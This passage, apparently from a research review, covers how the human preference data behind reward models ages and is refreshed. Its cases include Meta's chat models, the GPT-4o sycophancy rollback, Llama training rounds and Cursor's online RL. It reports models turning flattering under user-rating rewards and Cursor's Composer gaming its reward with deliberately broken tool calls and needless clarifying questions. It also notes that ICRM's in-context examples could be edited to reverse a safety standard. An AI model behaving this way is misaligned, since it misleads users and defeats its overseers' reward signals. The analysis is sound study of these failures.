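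The "lifelong" baselines apply RLHF or DPO to each century's labels, starting from either the most recent policy or the original one. The "extrapolative" baselines first predict future labels from the trend. Suppose a preference for answer A counts as +1 and a preference for B as −1. If a pair's label changes from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, linear extrapolation gives +5 two centuries later, so the pair gets more weight than one whose label never changed.

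| Method | PG-Follow: RLHF | PG-Follow: DPO | PG-Predict: RLHF | PG-Predict: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continuing | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, restarting | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line extrapolation, continuing | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Straight-line extrapolation, restarting | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, following the latest labels did slightly better than extrapolating, even at predicting later values. Continuing from the previous century's policy did about as well as restarting, so there is little sign that old values hurt the policy's performance.

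The RLHF scores are too erratic to support many conclusions. In some runs, training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. A simpler extrapolation method should also match the lifelong baseline, because its formula, as printed, repeats the latest labels. On PG-Follow with RLHF, this method scored 0.6 when continuing and 6.2 when restarting, so differences of a few points may be noise.

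Historical text is a weak substitute for preference labels. It contains no comparisons of chatbot answers, and the surviving books and legal documents reflect the views of people who could write and publish. Nearly all the text is in English. The models also began as Llama 3, which had already trained on modern text. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and they call the results exploratory. The framework's main advantage is that it can collect labels for the same pairs in every century, whereas the kidney study repeated its comparisons over two weeks at most.

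### Supplying current examples at scoring time

A developer can show a reward model current examples each time it scores an answer, instead of retraining it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) reports that ordinary reward models don't benefit from this. Its method, ICRM, trains a reward model with example pairs in the input, so that the model learns to infer the standard used to judge them.

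ICRM gives each answer a utility and a confidence score. The difference in utilities gives the probability that one answer wins, as in Bradley-Terry, and the confidence scores determine how certain that probability is. Training also pulls predictions toward 50%, most strongly when there are few examples. At the researchers' preferred setting, the ideal prediction for a training pair gives the chosen answer a 92% chance of winning with one example and 99% with 16.

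On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so ICRM's benefit is adaptability more than accuracy. When the examples favored more harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed standard on up to 89% of pairs. This is useful if people's standards have reversed, but it also lets anyone who can edit the examples reverse a safety standard.

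These tests reversed a whole standard or mixed two standards, but real updates are often more selective. For example, a developer may want to drop six-step answers but keep the warning, and the experiments don't show whether a few examples can convey such a change.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that examples showing only which answer won are not enough. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can keep making errors on some unfamiliar preferences even with unlimited examples of this kind, because when preferences are strong, choices poorly reflect how strong they are. In their model, when the gap between two answers' rewards grows from 1 to 4, the average choice rises only from 0.46 to 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1.

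Response time supplies the missing information, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives 2 for the smaller gap and 8 for the larger one, so the ratio grows with the strength of the preference. In a simulation with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69% to 88%. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, it raised accuracy from 63% to 71% with 16 examples.

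Given enough varied comparisons, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can recover the strength of a preference from choices alone. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, since their proof shows a limit of the simplified transformer. Response times would also be hard to use for chatbot answers, because a labeler may take longer just because an answer is long.

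No study compares retraining a judge with putting examples in its prompt for the same changed preference. Examples take effect at once and are easy to remove, but they make every scoring call longer. Retraining makes more sense for a change that affects most answers, such as a preference for brevity. Retraining also consistently made Singh and colleagues' judges better at evaluating newer models' answers, although the correct verdicts in that study never changed. Facts that change often are better kept in a record that the judge can consult, as long as the developer checks for gaps in the record and tests whether the judge uses it.

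### Relabeling the same pairs years apart

A decisive test would have new raters judge the same prompts and answers again after several years. Keeping the answers fixed would rule out unfamiliar text as the cause of any drop in a reward model's accuracy. The new raters should match the old ones in background and training, and use the same instructions and interface. If the instructions have changed, a second group should use the new version, to separate the effect of the new instructions from changes in raters' preferences. Bringing back some of the original raters would help show whether individuals had changed their minds.

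Each pair would need several labels in each period. If two raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, single labels from the two periods will differ on 27% of pairs even if nothing has changed. Taking the majority of five raters in each period cuts this to about 6%, assuming that all the pairs are equally hard. If preferences had really reversed on 10% of 500 pairs, the disagreement would rise to about 15%, well beyond sampling error. Repeating some comparisons within a few weeks would check the estimate of chance disagreement.

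Researchers could then train one reward model on the old labels, one on the new labels and one on both, and test all three on pairs from the same study that were not used in training. They should report accuracy separately for pairs whose majority label reversed and pairs whose majority label stayed the same. An outdated reward model would do badly mainly on the reversed pairs, while one that had forgotten earlier preferences would also do badly on the rest.

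## Two production systems: Meta's social chat models and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta and OpenAI have each described updating a model that millions of people were using with new human feedback. Meta retrained its reward models on a growing pool of comparisons, and the reward models stayed accurate on the older comparisons. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for one update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which chose what to disclose.

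### Meta's loop from traffic to new models

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven between January and July 2024, using internal tests and small trials. After the public launch on July 29, 2024, it released eight more, about three to six weeks apart, the last on March 25, 2025. (The paper dates the end of the project to April 2025 in one place and September 2025 in another.)

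Each cycle begins with conversations between users and the current model. Filters remove private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and no character may account for more than 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then read these conversations, or chat with the characters, and choose the more engaging of two responses. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses.

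Meta uses the comparisons to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The reward model scores several candidate responses to recent prompts, and the best become training examples. Meta also starts the new policy from Llama 3.1 70B, trains it on those examples, applies a small round of DPO for urgent fixes, and finishes with reinforcement learning. Earlier preferences therefore carry over mainly through stored data, and much less through the previous policy's parameters.

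If the new policy passes offline tests, Meta runs a live test. It typically gives the new version to a random 10% of users and the current version to another 10%, then compares the two groups' behavior over a week.

### Dated reward models on dated batches

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models from late 2024 on four batches of comparisons. Each model had trained on all the comparisons collected up to its date. Each cell below gives accuracy first on existing conversations that annotators read, then on conversations that annotators held themselves.

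| Training data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5%, 60.8% | 57.2%, 50.3% | 55.8%, 50.0% | 57.5%, 51.3% |
| October 18 | 71.5%, 63.4% | 72.1%, 64.4% | 55.7%, 51.0% | 55.5%, 52.1% |
| November 18 | 73.2%, 64.5% | 74.3%, 62.4% | 72.5%, 62.8% | 61.9%, 54.6% |
| December 29 | 74.2%, 64.4% | 73.5%, 63.1% | 75.4%, 64.8% | 74.2%, 66.9% |

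Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on older batches changed little, and the largest drop from one model to the next was 2 points. Backward transfer works out to +2.0 points for existing conversations and +1.4 for the annotators' own. Nie and colleagues consider these improvements small and infer that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

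These reward models all kept training on the old comparisons, so their stable scores on old batches don't show that they resist forgetting. In the Reddit experiment where a reward model lost 4.7 points under plain fine-tuning, the second stage used none of the old data. A comparable test here would fine-tune the September model on the October batch alone, and the paper reports no such run. The table does support cumulative retraining, which also did best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation with reward models hundreds of times smaller.

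The jumps on new batches look surprisingly large compared with the results of another experiment in the same paper. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user traffic, and the researchers trained reward models on part of the sample. On the rest, accuracy at matching a single annotator's label rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

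The paper doesn't specify whether the dated reward models were trained on the same pairs later used to test them. If they were, some of the jump is memorization; otherwise, the models may have learned something peculiar to each batch, such as the style of whichever model wrote the alternative responses. Either way, the September model scored close to chance on all the later conversations that annotators held themselves. The table doesn't show whether the reward model went out of date within weeks or was never much good on unfamiliar pairs.

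It also does not test reversed preferences. Nie and colleagues credit the lack of conflict between batches to annotation guidelines that they deliberately kept almost constant. Emoji may be an exception, because the researchers concluded that version 12, released in November, overused them, and they changed the guidelines and the data mix for later versions. If older comparisons that favored emoji stayed in the pool, the new labels would contradict some of them. Accuracy on the November batch still rose when the December data was added, but the batch average could easily hide a reversal limited to emoji.

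### What the live tests measured

The live tests measured breadth and depth of use. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which a person used the characters. Depth is the amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among people who used them at all. The table gives the percentage change in each measure from the version then in use, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth |
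|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | September 2024 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | September 2024 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | October 2024 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | November 2024 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | January 2025 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | February 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
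| 15 | March 2025 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

The paper's summary says that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by its own figures only six did, and only four of those had both intervals above zero. That is still a good record for a product where small improvements are hard to achieve.

Random assignment makes it likely that the new versions caused these changes, but it doesn't show that fresh preference data did, since each version changed many things at once. Version 9 introduced image generation, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with the version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. The paper reports no group of users who stayed on the launch version, so the weekly gains can't simply be added up. It also doesn't give the size of the preference batches or the results of candidates that Meta rejected before a live test.

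One live test isolated the effect of prompt age. The researchers compared reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is the paper's most direct evidence for refreshing data, but it covers only prompts, not preference labels.

Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's poor result to overoptimization. The reward model rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. Version 14 also exceeded that limit, at 68.1% on user prompts, yet it had the largest gain in breadth. The wide gap between version 12's two win rates may have been a better sign of overoptimization.

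A more basic objection is that people can use something more without being glad they did. They may send extra messages because a character is good company, because it keeps misunderstanding them, or because they find it hard to stop. Meta's annotators also chose responses for being engaging, so neither the labels nor the live tests measured whether users would later endorse their habits. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a joint study by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use causes harm, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

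Meta limited its use of one kind of user feedback, reactions such as a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these reactions but found the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often gave none to a useful clarifying question. Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples, and cited OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o as an example of the same problem.

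### The GPT-4o update

For each update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained model on good answers, then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

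OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The earlier account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, while the later one presents them as new to this update, so it isn't clear how much their role had changed.

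A small change in the weights on reward signals could have a large effect. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-rating reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points lower. If the original model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, this change reduces the best policy's share of honest answers from 73% to 12%.

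Testing the primary reward model in this example on its old comparisons would show no forgetting, because the policy changed only through the weight given to another signal. Developers who add a new source of feedback therefore need to test the policy's answers as well as the reward models.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live test liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

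Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *The New York Times*, based on interviews that they and colleagues held with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, that several versions of the update reached live testing. The winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

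OpenAI decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the previous version was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding by going back further.

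The first account promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer second account. There, OpenAI promised to

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- block releases over problems with behavior, even when live tests look good
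- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI later reported sycophancy measurements in the GPT-5 system card. According to figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI still uses user feedback. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request and trains continuously on signals that include users' preferences.

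The GPT-4o case is good evidence that an update can do well in offline and live tests and still make a model worse in an important way, since OpenAI had little reason to invent such a failure. It is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings were the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but neither they nor OpenAI published a comparison with the same update trained without that signal.

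### Testing user ratings as a reward

Meta ran a comparison of this kind on its general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart. They trained three Llama policies that differed only in the weight on this reward. All three were also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each policy answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

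| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The policies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, because farewells had often received hearts in the training data. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

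In this experiment, increasing the weight on user reactions while keeping the training otherwise the same made the policy warmer and less helpful. The GPT-4o case can't support a causal claim like this. The experiment didn't measure whether the policies agreed more with false statements, but that seems plausible because the heart model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) work out when this should happen. For the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, agreement with a user's false belief rises exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. They collected 64 answers of each kind to prompts that contained a mistake and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing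 the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels encourage sycophancy more when they come from the person who wrote the prompt, because that person may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. The paper doesn't test the conjecture, and existing preference datasets only partly support it.

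In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often the preferred response in a pair agreed with the user more than the rejected one did with how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable because the users were right. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, but 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the results suggest that human feedback does not always favor flattery and that some sources of it are safer than others.

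Some users want agreement. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy were positive about it. Other users don't notice sycophancy. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and rated both similarly high for helpfulness and reliability. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore unlikely to catch the subtler cases.

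The best evidence on how ratings relate to later regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realized it was false. The study couldn't test whether the same users would have rated a more careful answer higher.

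A rating collected weeks later might capture some of this regret, and OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction suggests a similar approach. But OpenAI does not explain in either of its accounts how it would measure it. Counting return visits would not have prevented the April release, because HH did well on that measure too.

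## How often deployed and open chat models refresh their preference data

Meta's account of its social chat models gives dates for both new comparisons and new releases. For most other chat models, the public knows when a version came out but not when people last compared answers for it. A new release doesn't show that the developer collected new human preferences, because the developer may have changed only the pretraining data, the training method or the system prompt.

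*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats ranking answers, training the reward model and training the policy as separate steps of RLHF. A developer can repeat some of these steps without the others, and releases and updates to written standards follow their own schedules.

| Event | What changes | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| People compare new answers | The preference dataset | Every model, until someone trains on the new data |
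| The developer retrains the reward model | The scores | The policy, and even the comparisons |
| The developer retrains the policy | The answers | The reward model and the comparisons |
| The developer releases a model | What users get | All the preference data |
| The developer revises its written standards | Instructions for labelers, model judges or the policy | Old labels and current models |

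A document's revision date can also be mistaken for a sign of further training. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on September 9, but it did so to clarify how it had tested the model's alignment.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic in 2022

The best early record of a regular refresh is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each cycle, crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between pairs of answers. The researchers then trained new reward models on these comparisons mixed with all the earlier ones, and trained new policies against those reward models.

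Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would have made the next batch of comparisons less varied too. The team therefore gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and from different weeks.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
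| The best of several answers, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| The weekly policies | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly phase refreshed only the helpfulness data. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons came from the starting model, so the final reward models were trained on recent judgments of helpfulness and older judgments of harm. A single "last updated" date for this dataset would not show that difference.

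Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresher comparisons helped when the amount of data stayed the same. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons on newer answers, though they caution that the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. The result isn't evidence about changing tastes, because five weeks is a short time and the newer answers were also better.

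New comparisons also became harder to learn from. The final reward model matched 74% of held-out labels on the starting model's answers, 70% on the selected answers and 67% on the weekly policies' answers. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good answers being harder to tell apart.

The updated models went back to crowdworkers, so the weekly schedule applied to a research project, not to public releases. It doesn't show how often Anthropic refreshes its preference data today.

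### Fourteen batches and five policies for Llama 2

Meta collected preference comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches but trained only five successive RLHF versions, and it described all of this in a single report on the finished models. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, for a total of 1,418,091.

Because the batches grew so quickly, the comparisons were more recent than a 14-week collection period suggests. The last four batches made up 55% of them, and the last three made up 45%. Suppose Meta had told its labelers to prefer short answers from week 12 onward, and every earlier label had favored long ones. If all comparisons had equal weight and the mix of topics stayed the same, the old standard would still have outweighed the new one, 55% to 45%. Giving the instruction a week earlier would have reversed those proportions.

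The reward models trained on public preference datasets as well as Meta's own comparisons. The team had started with the public datasets while waiting for its own labels, and kept them because it saw no harm to accuracy and hoped they would make the reward models harder to exploit. The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets. Older judgments therefore stayed in the training data as Meta collected new ones each week.

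The project also produced a rare report of forgetting in a production model. Meta improved its policies partly by sampling several answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. Up to the third RLHF version, it used only answers from the version immediately before. Overall quality kept improving, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, a form of replay that stores good answers instead of preference pairs. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

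Later batches also contained less information per comparison because, as the policies improved, labelers more often rated the two answers as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the labelers' preference on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs in which they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. A developer who refreshes on schedule may therefore need more labels each time to get the same amount of information. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, calls repeated rounds effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

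### Two data ages in Llama 3

A reward model and the policy trained with it can use preference data of different ages. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting new comparisons in each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained the reward model on all the comparisons available by then, after removing pairs with similar answers. For DPO, it mainly used the latest batches, because their answers were closer to what the current policy would write.

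Older judgments could still influence the policy through the reward model. In each round, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used the reward model to choose the best for supervised training. It then trained the resulting model with DPO, mostly on recent comparisons. If labelers had changed their minds between rounds, the supervised stage could have taught the old preference before DPO taught the new one. Meta doesn't report such a conflict.

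The Llama 3 team also corrected some of the model's habits without collecting new comparisons. In the early rounds, it found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its training data, much of it model-generated. It used rules to remove or modify this text, and reduced the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". In later rounds, it added instructions on tone and formatting when sampling candidate answers. A change in style between two releases is therefore weak evidence that a developer collected new preferences.

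Meta reports six rounds for Llama 3 but not their dates or length. Dividing the development time by six would give an average interval, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the rounds were evenly spaced. Companies disclosed less of this information after Llama 3. Stanford HAI notes in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its next flagship model.

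### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Some coding assistants are updated much more often because they learn from what users do instead of from paid comparisons. Cursor trains the Tab model in its code editor on whether programmers accept the model's suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an undated post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing an updated version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

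They illustrate the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Changing the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the threshold to 40%. The model would then learn to show fewer suggestions from the same record of user behavior, even though users' preferences had not changed. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to offer more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

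The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Both changes result partly and directly from the reward, which encourages the model to make no suggestion when its confidence is low.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 26, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's parameters, and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

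Almost all the training data comes from the latest version of the model. This suggests that Cursor doesn't replay much old feedback, although the post doesn't address replay directly. Regression tests can catch a loss of coding ability, but Cursor reports no test of whether the model retains preferences learned from earlier users. Forgetting may matter less here than in a chat model because current users keep supplying feedback on the tasks they care about, though a preference that matters only in rare situations would get less reinforcement.

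A short cycle also spreads mistakes in the reward quickly. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as by sending a malformed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the discarded examples never lowered its reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

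These systems refresh their feedback more often than any other documented here, but the feedback isn't a preference dataset in the usual sense, because a programmer accepts or rejects a single suggestion without comparing it with another answer to the same prompt. Programmers also accept suggestions quickly, typically within an hour for Composer, when they may not yet know whether the code will be easy to maintain. The method is harder to apply to general chat, where users often leave no sign of whether an answer helped. OpenAI's experience with thumbs ratings in GPT-4o is another reason for caution.

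Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release named models every few months. They give no evidence for this, and Cursor benefits from the contrast. Meta's social chat models, released every three to six weeks, are a partial exception.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about recent models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the AI Office's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show how much these summaries reveal about preference data.

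| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date placed on the EU market | July 23, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Latest date given for any training data | July 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Preference data | Listed for text and images, without a date, size or source | Not mentioned |
| Users' chats | May be used if users send feedback or allow it | May be used, subject to settings and opt-outs |

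Both companies added some data within weeks of release, but that data may not have included preference comparisons. A single new document of any kind could account for the latest date, so the most recent comparisons could be anywhere from a month to several years old.

Anthropic confirms that it used preference data during reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether people or models made the judgments. OpenAI's omission is harder to interpret because the company has described using human feedback for earlier models. It also states that its staff and vendors created data for GPT-6 Astra, and that experienced professionals produced examples of real knowledge work. Some of this work may have involved comparing answers, but this is unclear from the summary.

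OpenAI's summary covers GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the document could stay the same whether a later version used a large new batch of comparisons or none.

The size categories are also too broad to show whether a developer has refreshed its preference data. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the largest category on the form. All of Meta's own comparisons for Llama 2 came to about 1.1 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of that threshold, so a developer could replace an entire preference dataset of that size without changing category.

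A company's policy on user data lists permitted uses, and the company may not have made all of them. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if users give feedback, for example through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise choose to allow it. It may also use data from its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI says it used interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, but not interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, probably because that model had not yet been released.

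A chat that a company has permission to use may provide a recent prompt but no judgment of the answer, as in Meta's live test of newer prompts. To turn such a chat into a preference comparison, the developer still needs a second answer and a person or model to choose between them.

### Why transparency scores don't reveal the age of labels

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the EU summaries are meant to help people exercise rights over their data, especially copyright and data protection. A publisher checking whether a company used its articles doesn't need to know the date on which a labeler preferred one answer to another.

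The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80, graded 64 for transparency and usefulness, and is still reviewing the other 16. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but whose summaries the researchers couldn't find, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

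Grades vary widely among models with downloadable weights. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family received a B and a C+, and DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both. The grades cover all kinds of training content, so even a high grade doesn't mean the developer has dated its preference labels. None of the tracker's lists includes Qwen, Kimi, OLMo or Gemini 4, so it is unclear whether their developers have published summaries.

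*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, including the main sources of usage data and human-made data and the instructions given to data workers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

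The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies not scored before, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. However, scores also fell for companies that appeared in both years, by 29 points for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously made public.

Transparency scores measure how much outsiders can check, not how recent the preference data is. A company with a low score may still collect new comparisons every day.

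Without revealing any prompts or answers, a developer could publish the number of comparisons collected each quarter, the share made by people, the date of the labeling instructions, and the weight given to each quarter's data in training. Outsiders could then estimate how quickly a new preference would outweigh an old one.

### Changing the standards without new comparisons

In 2022, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Developers have since written much longer descriptions of how their models should behave. Revising these descriptions lets them update a model's training without asking people to compare more answers.

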